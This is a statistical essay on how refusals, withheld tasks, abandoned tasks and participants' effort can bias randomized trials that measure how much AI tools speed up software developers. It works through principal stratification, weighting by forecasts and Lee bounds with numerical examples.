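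Whether developers turn down low pay is probably connected to how much AI helps them, but the direction is unclear. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with AI, and less-educated people gained substantially more. If something similar held among programmers, low pay would drive away highly qualified people whom AI helps relatively little, and the measured uplift would be too high. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject with AI or with traditional materials. Skill at getting good answers out of the AI and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People without that skill gained little or did worse. If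 the developers who turn down $50 are the skilled AI users, the measured uplift is too low. Neither experiment involved experienced developers working on their own code.

METR's lower-bound argument is stronger for withheld tasks than for refusals. Developers said they withheld tasks because of the ban on AI, and their forecasts seem partly accurate. People who refuse to join may do so because of the uplift they expect, their enjoyment of AI or the pay, and METR has not measured how much AI helps them.

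### TFD's rough correction

TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer. The largest was a 25% reduction in time, an uplift of 1.33. Some of that is probably luck, since the highest of 57 noisy estimates will usually be too high. TFD's model reduces this problem by pulling extreme values toward the average.

TFD then tried to guess what the trial would have found with nothing missing. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helps more on the missing half. For tasks, it added the 7-point difference between the two groups of forecasts to the overall saving of 6%, which gives 13% for the missing tasks and an average of about 9.5%. The same steps starting from the top developer's 25% give 32% and an average of about 28.5%. The midpoint of the two averages is 19%. TFD reported 20%, an uplift of 1.25, but cautioned that it had deliberately chosen inputs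 that favored large speedups and that the result was not a best guess.

Little evidence supports the assumption that half is missing. TFD based it on METR's remarks about refusals, which gave no count, and on the 30% to 50% of developers who withheld some tasks. That range is a share of developers, not of tasks. If 40% of developers each withheld one task in five, and everyone had the same number of tasks, only 8% of the tasks would be missing.

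On the other hand, TFD's guess about how much AI helps on the missing work may be far too low. It is based on tasks that developers were willing to submit, so it is at most a 32% time saving, or an uplift of 1.47. The withheld tasks in the ten-task example have an uplift of 10. The table gives the true uplift under each combination of these assumptions, using the average of logs and an uplift of 1.06 for the tasks in the trial.

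| | AI gives an uplift of 1.47 on missing tasks | AI gives an uplift of 10 on missing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8% of tasks missing | 1.09 | 1.27 |
| 50% of tasks missing | 1.25 | 3.26 |

TFD's estimate of 1.25 is about what one would get if very few tasks were missing but AI made those tasks ten times as fast. The estimate could be roughly right even though the assumption about missing tasks is probably wrong, or it could be much too high or too low.

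Records of the withheld tasks would narrow the range. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2019) relates the total bias to the part that recorded characteristics explain and to how strongly differences in the effect drive people's decisions to take part. In an AI trial, the natural characteristic to record is the developer's forecast, with and without AI, for every task she considers, including those she withholds. METR has these forecasts only for the tasks developers submitted.

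## What goes wrong when tasks assigned to the no-AI condition are left unfinished?

Developers abandon tasks after random assignment, so a comparison of finished tasks may partly measure a difference in the kind of tasks finished in each condition. METR did not report how many tasks were left unfinished in its second trial, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a coin flip puts 100 tasks in each condition, and developers forecast that 60 tasks in each group will be short and 40 will be long. Short tasks take an hour without AI and 48 minutes with it, and long tasks take five hours without AI and four with it, so the uplift is 1.25 for both. Developers finish every short task in both conditions. They finish 35 of the long tasks when AI is allowed and 20 when it isn't, for totals of 95 and 80 finished tasks.

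The average time, calculated in logs, is 1.45 hours for the 95 tasks finished with AI allowed and 1.50 hours for the 80 finished without it, an apparent uplift of only 1.03. Most of the benefit is missing from this estimate because long tasks make up 37% of the finished work in the AI-allowed group and 25% in the no-AI group. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where a treatment can affect which patients survive. A comparison of survivors is then a comparison of two different populations, and the result has no defined causal meaning until researchers refine the question.

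### Four kinds of task

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a remedy called principal stratification. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) notes that James Robins had already suggested in 1986 that researchers study the patients who would survive under either treatment. Rubin had come across the problem in the early 1990s while advising on a drug trial for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The trial was meant to compare patients' quality of life after two years, but many died before then.

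The method groups people or tasks by what would happen to them under both conditions, rather than by what did happen under one. In an AI trial there are four such groups, or principal strata:

| | Would finish without AI | Would not finish without AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would finish with AI allowed | Finished either way: 80 | Finished only with AI: 15 | 95 |
| Would not finish with AI allowed | Finished only without AI: 0 | Never finished: 5 | 5 |
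| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A task's stratum depends on what would happen under both results of the coin flip, so the flip can't change it. Each group of 100 tasks therefore has about the same mix of strata, and comparing the groups within one stratum is as fair as the original random assignment.

Researchers can observe only the table's row and column totals in the trial. To fill in the four cells, they usually assume monotonicity, which here means that AI never prevents a developer from finishing a task she would have finished without it. The "finished only without AI" cell is then zero, and they can find the other three by subtraction.

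Monotonicity may not hold exactly. A coding agent could make such a mess of a task that the developer gives up, or she could start several agents and forget about one. But only five AI-allowed tasks went unfinished, so AI prevented at most five completions. If it prevented all five, the strata would be 75, 20, 5 and 0, which is not very different from the strata under monotonicity.

In METR's first trial, developers left almost as many tasks unfinished with AI allowed as without it. If AI never prevents a task from being finished, the finished tasks in the two groups should therefore be similar. But if it sometimes does, AI could have helped developers finish a few tasks and kept them from finishing a few others. The finished tasks in the two groups would then differ, even though about as many were missing from each.

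Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives an example in which comparing survivors reverses the sign of a drug's effect. In the example, 20% of patients would live with or without the drug, and it raises their quality-of-life score from 700 to 900. Another 40% would live only with the drug, with a score of 600, and 20% would live only without it, with a score of 800. The rest would die either way. Survivors who took the drug average 700 and survivors who didn't average 750, so the drug appears to lower quality of life by 50 points, even though it adds 200 points for the patients who would live either way.

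### Work that gets done only with AI

Only the 80 tasks in the "finished either way" stratum have both a T0 and a T1, so only they have an uplift in completion time. The 15 tasks finished only with AI are also a gain, since developers finish 19% more tasks, but a ratio of completion times excludes them.

Rubin objects to filling in quality-of-life scores for patients who died, because the scores are undefined rather than missing. Unfinished tasks are only partly analogous. A developer who abandons a tedious 20-hour task could presumably have finished it if someone had insisted, and then its T0 would be 20 hours. But that would be her time in a different experiment, which bans AI and also forces people to finish. If she abandoned the task because she didn't know how to do it without AI, T0 may be undefined too.

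Researchers can avoid the difficulty by choosing an outcome that every task has, such as whether a developer finished it within a certain number of working hours. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* points out that such comparisons keep their causal meaning because they use everyone the trial randomized. In the example, developers finish 60 tasks in each condition within three hours per task. Within four hours, they finish 95 with AI allowed and 60 without AI. Within five hours, they finish 95 with AI allowed and 80 without.

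AI's advantage is therefore 0, 35 or 15 tasks, depending on the time limit. All three figures are correct, but none is an uplift. The 35 combines 20 long tasks that AI shortens from five hours to four with 15 that would never get done without it. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) likewise criticizes combined outcomes in general for mixing the effect on survival with the effect on the outcome of interest. *Causal Inference for All* (2026) defines effects that cover every participant by adding up components from different strata, but estimating those components requires untestable assumptions much like the ones that follow.

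### Estimating uplift from forecasts

If monotonicity holds, every finished no-AI task belongs to the "finished either way" stratum, and their average time is the T0 that researchers want. T1 is harder to estimate because the 95 finished AI-allowed tasks include 80 from that stratum and 15 that developers would have abandoned without AI, and researchers can't tell which are which.

Ding and Lu (2016), in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*, handle the mixture by weighting. A principal score is the probability that a task belongs to a given stratum, judging by what researchers knew before the coin flip. Let X be that information, here the forecast. Let p1(X) be the share of tasks with that forecast that developers finish with AI allowed, and p0(X) the share they finish without it. The probability that a finished AI-allowed task would also have been finished without AI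 is

weight = p0(X) / p1(X).

For short tasks the weight is 1, because developers finish all of them in both conditions. For long tasks it is 20/35, or 0.57, so the 35 long AI-allowed tasks count as 20, which matches the no-AI group. The weighted average time with AI is 1.20 hours, and dividing 1.50 by 1.20 gives the correct uplift of 1.25.

Researchers can calculate the weights without looking at completion times, so they can't choose the version that gives the most appealing uplift. They can also check the weights by comparing the weighted AI-allowed tasks with the finished no-AI tasks on anything else they recorded before the coin flip. If the AI-allowed tasks still come from much older projects after weighting, for example, the model for the scores needs more work.

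Becker and colleagues already included the forecast in their regression. Doing so would also give 1.25 here, because the uplift is the same on short and long tasks. Weighting is more useful when the uplift varies with the forecast, because it averages over the right mix of tasks.

Some tasks will still be in progress when a trial ends. *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (2026) adapts the weighting to data in which some final times are not yet known.

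### When forecasts aren't enough

The weights work only under what Ding and Lu call principal ignorability. In the example, this assumption means that when AI is allowed, the long tasks developers would have abandoned without it take as long on average as the long tasks they would have finished without it. The trial's data can't test this, because nobody can tell the two kinds of task apart. The table shows what happens if the assumption is wrong. The uplift on tasks finished either way is 1.25 in every row.

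| Time with AI on the 15 tasks finished only with AI | Uplift from comparing all finished tasks | Uplift after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| 4 hours (assumption holds) | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| 8 hours | 0.93 | 1.16 |

In the first row, the weighted estimate is about as far from the true value as the unweighted one, but in the opposite direction. Weighting helps in the other two rows, though it removes only part of the error in the last row.

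The last row may be the most realistic. Developers often discover only after starting a task that it is harder than it looked. Such tasks are more likely to be abandoned and will probably take longer with AI too. Forecasts in METR's first trial correlated at about 0.6 with actual times, which leaves roughly two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The first row is also possible, because a developer might abandon exactly the jobs she knows an agent could do quickly.

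Ding and Lu recommend that researchers always show how their estimate changes as the assumption fails by different amounts. For the "finished either way" stratum, researchers need to vary only one number, the ratio of the average times in the two kinds of finished AI-allowed task. The three rows above correspond to ratios of one half, 1 and 2 among the long tasks. *Multiply robust estimation of causal effects under principal ignorability* (2020) offers estimators that can remain accurate despite some mistakes in the statistical models, but they still depend on the assumption.

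Better information collected before random assignment would help more. In Rubin's example, patients' quality of life at the start of the trial almost perfectly predicts their stratum. Comparing patients who started at about 800 then recovers the 200-point benefit without guessing who would have lived. Rubin warns that measurements taken after assignment don't help in the same way, because the treatment may already have changed them. The same problem applies to a developer's progress before she gives up on a task.

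An AI trial could ask developers, for each task they submit, whether they would finish it if it were assigned to the no-AI condition. METR asked for time forecasts but has not reported asking this. The answers would probably predict abandonment better than time forecasts do, though people sometimes abandon dull tasks they said they would finish.

### Separating the strata by their times alone

Another approach, a mixture model, uses completion times to separate the two kinds of finished AI-allowed task. Researchers assume that the log times in each stratum follow a bell curve, then find the two curves that best fit the combined data. This approach doesn't require principal ignorability, but it depends on the curves having the assumed shape and being far enough apart.

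*Principal stratification in the Twilight Zone* (Feller, Greif and colleagues, 2016) shows how often this method fails even when the assumed shape is exactly right. The paper simulates data from two bell curves of equal width, one supplying about a third of the observations, and tries to recover the distance between their centers. With 200 observations and centers half a standard deviation apart, the method was about equally likely to find no difference, to get the direction wrong or to get it right. With centers three-quarters of a standard deviation apart and 2,000 observations, it gave a correct answer only 70% of the time. For comparison, METR's second trial had a little over 800 tasks across both conditions.

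Two overlapping curves look almost like one. The estimated distance between them depends on how much more the combined data spread out than a single curve would. If the sample happens to spread slightly less than a single curve would, the best estimate is zero. The estimated direction depends on whether the data lean to one side, which is even harder to measure because a few extreme values can change the result.

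If a mixture model finds no difference between the two kinds of finished AI-allowed task, it gives them the same average time, and the estimated uplift returns to the 1.03 from comparing all finished tasks. If it gets the direction of the difference wrong, the estimate will be even worse. Feller and colleagues also found that adding background information to the model can make these failures more likely, unless researchers add assumptions such as principal ignorability.

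Researchers who trust neither method can calculate the highest and lowest uplift that fit the data by assuming first that the 15 extra tasks were the slowest of the 95, and then that they were the fastest.

### Is this the right group to study?

In *Principal Stratification*, Pearl (2011) objected that researchers were using the method without explaining why a particular stratum mattered. "Frameworks should serve, not alter research questions," he wrote. He accepted that patients who would survive under either treatment may sometimes be the right group to study. But he noted that researchers generally can't identify who belongs to a stratum, and that membership may change outside the study, where incentives differ. In an AI trial, a developer might finish a tedious task by hand because METR is paying her by the hour, but abandon the same task in an ordinary week.

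Dawid and Didelez (2012) went further in *Imagine a Can Opener*, arguing that a stratum means something only if one could, in principle, predict from facts available beforehand how each person would respond to each assignment. If someone's response depends partly on chance, there is no fact about which stratum they belong to. They also pointed out that people often don't react as they said they would, which is a problem for any trial that asks developers whether they will finish.

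Whether a developer abandons a task seems to depend partly on chance, such as whether she slept badly or a more urgent bug came in. If so, the table of 80, 15, 0 and 5 is still a useful way to think about the bias, but the 80 may not correspond to a fixed set of tasks.

Other statisticians replied that some strata are worth studying even if nobody can identify their members. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in their *Commentary on "Principal stratification"*, defended the method for HIV vaccine trials, where researchers may want to know whether a vaccine makes the disease milder in people who would catch the virus anyway. In a later panel discussion, *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected to the vaccine example, saying, "You have no idea who those individuals are," and that nobody would know who they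 were in the next population either. Devan Mehrotra then defended the method, which his team had used for the prespecified main analysis of a major trial.

Critics also object that the stratum could be tiny or even empty, and that estimating its effect requires assumptions no experiment could disprove, as *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* explains. In the 95-and-80 example, the stratum is clearly large. If AI never prevents completion, researchers can also identify half of its members, because every finished no-AI task belongs to it.

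The "finished either way" stratum won't stay the same size. As AI improves and developers become less willing to work without it, they may finish only 30 no-AI tasks out of 100. The uplift in this stratum would then describe less than a third of the submitted work, probably the part where AI makes the least difference. The estimate could stay at 1.25 for years while AI became far more useful, because the tasks AI helped most would keep moving into the "finished only with AI" stratum. An organization tracking AI progress should therefore report the share of tasks finished in each condition alongside the uplift.

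Some tasks would change strata depending on whether a trial counts them as finished when the developer submits the code or when the project accepts it. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* considers the same stratum in trials of online therapy, where it consists of people who would complete either of two programs, and warns that completion can be hard to define there.

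### Missing people and tasks

Principal stratification can't correct for people who never joined the trial or tasks that developers never submitted. It groups tasks by whether they would be finished under each random assignment, and estimating those groups requires data on finished and unfinished tasks in both conditions, which refusals and withheld tasks don't provide. METR considered refusals and withheld tasks more serious problems than unfinished tasks in its second trial, so even a perfect correction for unfinished tasks would leave most of the bias.

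The method can also exclude people who did join, such as the developer in METR's second trial who finished none of their no-AI tasks. If researchers estimate principal scores separately for each developer, this developer's p0 is zero, so every AI-allowed task they finished gets zero weight. The uplift estimate then leaves them out, although someone who never finishes a task without AI may well be among those who benefit most from it. If researchers instead pool all developers, they must assume that this developer's tasks resemble everyone else's.

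### Discouragement and rivalry

Some developers finish their no-AI tasks but work differently because of the assignment. A developer who is annoyed at losing AI may work slowly or do the task when she is tired. That makes T0 longer and inflates the measured uplift. If a task would normally take her 2 hours without AI and 1.6 hours with it, the uplift is 1.25. If her annoyance raises the no-AI time to 2.5 hours, the measured uplift becomes 1.56.

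Another developer may work unusually hard without AI to prove that he doesn't need it. If he finishes the same task in 1.8 hours, the measured uplift shrinks to 1.13. Researchers sometimes call this the John Henry effect, after the railroad worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes its framework from a handbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, which lists both problems under the names resentful demoralization and compensatory rivalry.

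Discouragement seems more likely than rivalry in METR's second trial, given how unpleasant some participants found working without AI. At least in the first trial, METR paid by the hour and let developers choose the order of their tasks, so they lost no money by putting off no-AI work or doing it slowly. Rivalry may have been stronger in early 2025, when many programmers still doubted that AI was useful to them. METR has published no measurements of effort in either trial, so both suggestions are guesses.

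Weighting the finished tasks can't correct for changes in effort. The discouraged developer does take two and a half hours when she can't use AI, so the estimate correctly describes the ban's effect on her, but it overstates how much AI helps compared with working normally without it. Discouragement can also leave tasks unfinished, since a developer who dislikes the assignment may work slowly or quit. If the most discouraged developers quit, their slow times disappear from the data, and the remaining T0s look closer to normal than they would if everyone had finished.

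Researchers could look for changes in effort by checking whether no-AI times grow relative to the original forecasts as the trial goes on. They could also use screen recordings to see whether developers take more breaks during no-AI tasks. Neither check would detect a developer who was discouraged from the first day and thought more slowly.

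## How much can bounds recover?

Weighting the finished tasks gives a single estimate, which is right only if an untestable assumption holds. A researcher who doubts the assumption can instead calculate bounds, the lowest and highest uplift that fit the data. The distance between them depends on how much the researcher assumes.

### Filling in the worst case

The simplest method gives every missing result the most extreme value it could have had, first in one direction and then in the other. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the statistician William Cochran tried this in 1953 on surveys with missing answers but abandoned it because the results were often too vague. The economist Charles Manski applied the idea to causal questions in 1990.

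The method works when the outcome has natural limits. In the example from the previous section, each condition has 100 tasks, and developers finish 95 with AI allowed and 80 without it. Suppose reviewers accept the code from 76 of the 95 tasks and from 64 of the 80. If developers had finished everything, reviewers would have accepted between 76 and 81 of the AI-allowed tasks and between 64 and 84 of the no-AI tasks. The effect of AI on acceptance is therefore between −8 and +17 percentage points. That range is 25 points wide because 5% of the results are missing in one group and 20% in the other. In general,

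width = (share missing with AI + share missing without AI) × (highest possible value − lowest possible value).

The logarithm of completion time has no highest or lowest possible value, so the worst-case bounds on average log uplift are infinitely far apart. A researcher can impose limits on completion time, but those limits largely determine the resulting range. If every unfinished task would have taken between six minutes and 100 hours, the uplift on all 100 tasks is between 0.49 and 2.74. The trial's data can't show which ceiling is right, and raising it to 1,000 hours widens the range to between 0.43 and 4.34.

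Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, faced this difficulty when studying the Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people. The government had admitted applicants by lottery, but only people with jobs have wages, and four years later more than 40% of the applicants had no job. Lee filled in the missing wages with values from $2.46 to $15.96 an hour, following a version of the method that Horowitz and Manski developed for experiments. The resulting bounds on the program's effect on log wages were −0.75 and 0.80, which means the program could have cut wages by about half or doubled them.

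An AI trial could raise the lower bound with little extra effort by recording how long developers work on a task before giving up. If someone works for three hours without AI and then quits, T0 must be more than three hours. If developers spent three hours on each of the 20 unfinished no-AI tasks, the lower bound on uplift under the 100-hour ceiling would rise from 0.49 to 0.96. The upper bound wouldn't change, because nobody knows how much longer the tasks would have taken.

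### Comparing medians

Researchers don't need a ceiling if they compare medians and rank unfinished tasks as the slowest. The median of the 100 no-AI tasks is then roughly the 50th fastest, which is at the 62.5th percentile of the 80 finished tasks. With AI allowed, the 50th fastest is at the 52.6th percentile of the 95 finished tasks. In the example, both are short tasks, taking an hour without AI and 48 minutes with it, so the ratio is the correct 1.25.

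This comparison covers every submitted task and requires only that the unfinished ones would have taken longer than the median. That is plausible for tasks developers abandon as too hard or tedious, but less so for tasks they drop because a colleague has already fixed the bug.

Even without that assumption, the median has finite bounds. If all the unfinished tasks would have been the fastest, the medians would be at the 37.5th percentile of the finished no-AI tasks and the 47.4th percentile of the finished AI-allowed tasks. In a real trial, researchers could find the times at both ends of these ranges and report the lowest and highest ratios.

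However, the median gives little information about long tasks. If the 20 unfinished no-AI tasks would each have taken 20 hours without AI and two hours with it, the ratio of medians would still be 1.25. The ratio also equals the average uplift only under special conditions, such as AI speeding up every task by the same factor. If developers finish fewer than half of their no-AI tasks, the median time for those tasks is itself missing.

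### Trimming the larger group

Lee's own method gives bounds on an average without any ceiling. It relies on monotonicity, the earlier assumption that AI never prevents a developer from finishing a task. The 95 finished AI-allowed tasks then consist of 80 that developers would also finish without AI and 15 extra ones. Researchers can't tell which 15 are extra, but they know what share to remove:

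share to trim = (0.95 − 0.80) / 0.95 = 15.8%.

They then consider the two most extreme possibilities.

1. The average no-AI time, calculated in logs, is 1.50 hours. This figure stays the same throughout.
2. Suppose the extra tasks were the 15 slowest. Removing them leaves 60 short tasks and 20 long ones, with an average of 1.20 hours. The uplift is 1.50/1.20, or 1.25.
3. Suppose instead that they were the 15 fastest. Removing them leaves 45 short tasks and 35 long ones, with an average of 1.62 hours. The uplift is 1.50/1.62, or 0.92.

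The uplift is therefore between 0.92 and 1.25. The true value is at the top of this range because the extra tasks in this example were among the slowest. Lee proved that no narrower range is valid without more data or stronger assumptions. In the Job Corps data, 61% of the people offered a place had jobs after four years, against 57% of the others, so he trimmed 6.8% of the wages in the first group. This narrowed the bounds on the effect to −0.019 and 0.093, a fourteenth of the worst-case width.

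Like the weighted estimate, these bounds apply only to tasks that developers would finish in either condition.

The bounds also widen quickly as developers abandon more no-AI work. In every row of the next table, developers finish 95 AI-allowed tasks and abandon long no-AI tasks before short ones, and the true uplift is 1.25.

| No-AI tasks finished | Share of AI-allowed tasks trimmed | Bounds on uplift |
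|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0% | 1.25 |
| 90 | 5% | 1.14 to 1.25 |
| 80 | 16% | 0.92 to 1.25 |
| 60 | 37% | 0.49 to 1.25 |
| 30 | 68% | 0.25 to 1.25 |

By the fourth row, the data are consistent with anything from a severe slowdown to a modest speedup. Trimming is useful when a few no-AI tasks go unfinished, as in METR's first trial, but it would be of little use in a trial where most of them went unfinished.

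If coding agents sometimes cause developers to abandon tasks, monotonicity fails. Lee describes a way around this that Zhang and Rubin proposed in 2003. In the example, AI could have prevented at most five completions, so at least 75 finished tasks in each group are comparable. Researchers trim five tasks from the no-AI group and 20 from the AI-allowed group, from whichever ends give the most extreme results. Without the monotonicity assumption, the bounds widen to 0.81 and 1.39. The method works only if the two completion rates add up to more than 100%, as 95% and 80% do.

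*Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) offers a compromise for cases in which monotonicity fails for a small share of people. That may suit AI trials, where an agent probably ruins a task occasionally.

### Narrowing the bounds with forecasts

Lee also showed that trimming separately within groups defined before random assignment never widens the bounds. In an AI trial, researchers could group tasks by the developer's forecast.

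In the example so far, every long task takes four hours with AI, so trimming within groups would give exactly 1.25. Real times vary, so suppose that, of the 35 long tasks finished with AI allowed, ten take two hours, 15 take four hours and ten take eight. The bounds are then 0.92 and 1.36 without forecasts, and 1.15 and 1.36 with them. The 0.92 bound assumes that the 15 extra tasks include short ones. With forecasts, we can rule this out because developers finish every short task in both conditions.

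Real forecasts would help less. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that the width of the bounds is proportional to the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the recorded information doesn't explain, provided that this standard deviation is about the same for all kinds of people or tasks. A forecast that correlates with the outcome at r leaves a fraction √(1 − r²) of the original standard deviation. If the correlation of about 0.6 from METR's first trial also holds in logs, the bounds would narrow by only a fifth. A correlation of 0.9 would narrow them by more than half. Forecasts help more if they also predict which tasks developers will abandon, as they do in the example.

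Semenova applied the method to wages in the Job Corps data 90 weeks after the lottery, using up to 5,177 characteristics of each applicant. When she used these characteristics only to decide which group to trim, the bounds on the effect on log wages were −0.027 and 0.111, so the program could have lowered or raised wages. When she also used them to explain employment and wages, the bounds were 0.040 and 0.046, which means the program raised wages by between 4% and 5%.

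Those narrow bounds reflect only the uncertainty from missing wages. The 95% confidence region, which also allows for sampling error, ran from 0.001 to 0.078. That region assumes only a few of the 5,177 facts matter, and without this assumption it included zero. An AI trial with 16 or 57 developers could not choose among thousands of facts in this way, but a few well-chosen questions about each task might provide much of the same benefit.

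Lee's bounds for week 90 were extremely narrow, 4.2% to 4.3%, because almost equal shares of the two groups had jobs, which left little to trim. But Semenova also found that the program had raised employment for some kinds of applicant and lowered it for others. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the employed people in the two groups looked comparable when they weren't. The nearly equal numbers of unfinished tasks in METR's first trial could conceal similar offsetting effects.

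As a partial check for this situation, Lee suggests comparing what researchers recorded beforehand about the finished cases in each group. In METR's first trial, the average forecast was ten minutes longer for finished AI-allowed tasks than for finished no-AI tasks. Chance could easily explain that gap, and so could developers dropping some longer tasks when they couldn't use AI.

When the effect runs in both directions, Semenova's version trims a different group for each kind of task. If AI helps people finish routine fixes but leads them to abandon large redesigns, researchers would trim the AI-allowed group among the fixes and the no-AI group among the redesigns. They would need enough unfinished tasks of each kind to see the pattern, and METR's first trial had only 13 in total, which is too few. Balancing the random assignment within groups, such as each developer's own list of tasks,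 also changes the statistical uncertainty. *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) shows how to calculate that uncertainty for Lee's method.

### Going back for the missing results

Researchers can sometimes collect some of the missing results instead of relying entirely on statistical corrections. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) proposes following up a random sample of the missing cases, then applying worst-case bounds to whatever is still missing.

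Suppose METR picked ten of the 20 unfinished no-AI tasks at random and persuaded developers to finish eight of them. Those eight would represent 16 of the 20, leaving only 4% of the no-AI results missing. If developers also finished four of the five unfinished AI-allowed tasks, 1% would be missing there. With limits of six minutes and 100 hours, the upper bound would be about 1.4 times the lower one, down from 5.6 times before the follow-up. METR would also have to decide whether a T0 obtained by pressing a developer is the one it wanted to measure.

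The people who are hardest to reach can differ a great deal from the rest. *Attrition in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Molina-Millán and Macours, 2025) examines four experiments in which researchers searched intensively for missing participants. Leaving out the people found only through that search could make the estimated effect much too high or much too low, even when the same share was missing from each group. The paper uses data on these people to adjust for those who were never found.

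A stronger assumption would turn the bounds into a single estimate. Suppose METR sends reminders and records how many each task needs. Developers finish 80 AI-allowed tasks after at most one reminder and 95 after three, but they need three reminders to finish 80 no-AI tasks. If both groups of tasks rank in the same order by how hard it is to get developers to finish them, the first 80 AI-allowed tasks are the counterparts of the 80 no-AI tasks, and researchers can compare them directly.

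That assumption is doubtful here, though it may be reasonable for a survey, where some people are just slow to answer letters. A developer who loves agents may finish her AI-allowed tasks at once and never touch the others, so she would rank first on the AI-allowed tasks and last on the others.

### Have AI experiments used bounds?

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap who all had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The employees worked in pairs on a short planning document. Half of the pairs used AI however they liked, and the others had to meet, talk the plan through and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. In the first group, 4.1% of pairs produced no document, compared with 26.8% in the second.

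Among pairs that produced a document, the imposed procedure lowered the average score by 4.96 points out of 22. Farach and colleagues trimmed 23.7% of the documents from the first group and got bounds of −7.01 and −3.34 points. If monotonicity holds, selective dropout therefore can't account for all of the harm. Time of day may still explain it, because the first group worked in the morning and the second in the afternoon, and trimming doesn't correct for that difference.

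In a second task in the same experiment, employees wrote a document alone after one of two kinds of training, and 37% of one group and 55% of the other never submitted it. The bounds on the difference in scores ran from −1.58 to +1.90, which is too wide to tell which training led to higher scores.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) also reports Lee's bounds, because people were more likely to quit when they had to discuss their beliefs with an AI that argued against them. In the first of its two experiments, 32 people dropped out of those conversations, compared with three in the two control conditions combined. The researchers first filled in the missing answers by assuming that the conversation had no effect on anyone who quit. They added the bounds because that calculation doesn't show what would happen if the assumption were wrong.

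Neither experiment measured how productive people are with and without AI. METR called the estimate from its second trial a likely lower bound but calculated no formal bounds. TFD's correction is a single rough figure. Trimming would require counts of unfinished tasks, which METR didn't publish.

Researchers also need to record information about people before they leave. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes an experiment in which 91 of 840 people left after random assignment, most of them while reading the briefing pages. The researchers calculated Lee's bounds but couldn't narrow them by demographic group, because 86 of the 91 had withdrawn through the recruitment site Prolific, which then hides their details. The bounds for one main comparison were 0.05 and 0.43, both positive, but including sampling error widened the range to −0.28 to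 0.76. Sampling error was therefore a bigger problem than dropout in that experiment.

### Withheld tasks have no upper bound

Like principal stratification, trimming can't account for withheld tasks, because they were never randomized. The trial's data don't show how many such tasks there are or limit how much AI could help with them. Any upper bound on uplift for a developer's whole workload therefore has to rest on the analyst's assumptions.

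The analyst can, however, turn the question around and calculate how large the uplift on withheld tasks would need to be for the overall uplift to reach some target. Let q be the share of all tasks that developers withhold. Averaging in logs,

log(uplift needed on withheld tasks) = [log(target) − (1 − q) × log(measured uplift)] / q.

Starting from TFD's 6% time saving, an uplift of 1.06, the table shows what the withheld tasks would have to average.

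| Overall uplift | 10% of tasks withheld | 20% withheld | 50% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 33 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 590 | 25 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 34,000 | 190 | 8.5 |

If developers withheld a fifth of their tasks, an overall uplift of 2 would require AI to do the withheld tasks 25 times as fast on average. That is hard to believe, since even the developer who told METR about avoiding 20-hour jobs expected AI to do them only ten times as fast. If developers withheld half their tasks, the required average would be 3.8, which is easy to believe.

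The same arithmetic applies to the threefold speedup that the median respondent reported in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers. The survey and the trial covered different groups, so the two figures can differ. But if both were correct for the developers in the trial, the trial must have missed a large part of their work.

Sampling error matters less than the share withheld. METR's interval for newly recruited developers runs from a 15% reduction in time to a 9% increase. Using either end of that interval instead of 6% changes the 25 to 17 or 45, and the 3.8 to 3.4 or 4.4.

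The trial can miss most of the work even if only a minority of developers stay out and those who join withhold only a minority of their tasks, which METR says seems to be the case. If 60% of eligible developers join and each submits 80% of their tasks, the trial covers 48% of the work, assuming everyone has equally many tasks. The measured uplift of 1.06 would then be compatible with an overall uplift of 2 across all eligible developers if uplift on the missing work averaged only 3.6.

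A finite upper bound does exist for uplift in total hours, because a task can't take less than no time. Suppose AI saves 6% of the hours on submitted tasks, and withheld tasks would account for a share h of all the hours a developer needs without AI. Even if AI did the withheld tasks instantly, the uplift could be no more than

1 / [0.94 × (1 − h)].

This is 1.33 if h is a fifth and 2.13 if h is a half. So if withheld tasks make up a fifth of the unaided hours, an overall uplift of 2 in total hours is impossible, however much AI speeds up the withheld tasks. But h can be large even when few tasks are withheld, if those tasks are very long, as in the earlier example where two tasks out of ten made up 71% of the hours.

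### The records that would help most

Both calculations depend on knowing how much work is missing. The most useful addition to a future trial would be a full list of each developer's tasks, which researchers should start before they invite anyone to take part. A list started after a developer joins can already omit tasks the developer has decided to keep out of the randomization. Listing tasks is easier in open-source projects than it would be in most workplaces, because their lists of bugs and planned features are usually public. Researchers could therefore also see what developers who refused to take part were working on.

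The list would replace the guess about q with a count. To estimate h, researchers would also need developers' forecasts for the withheld tasks. If developers exaggerate how long those tasks would take without AI, both h and the ceiling will be too high.

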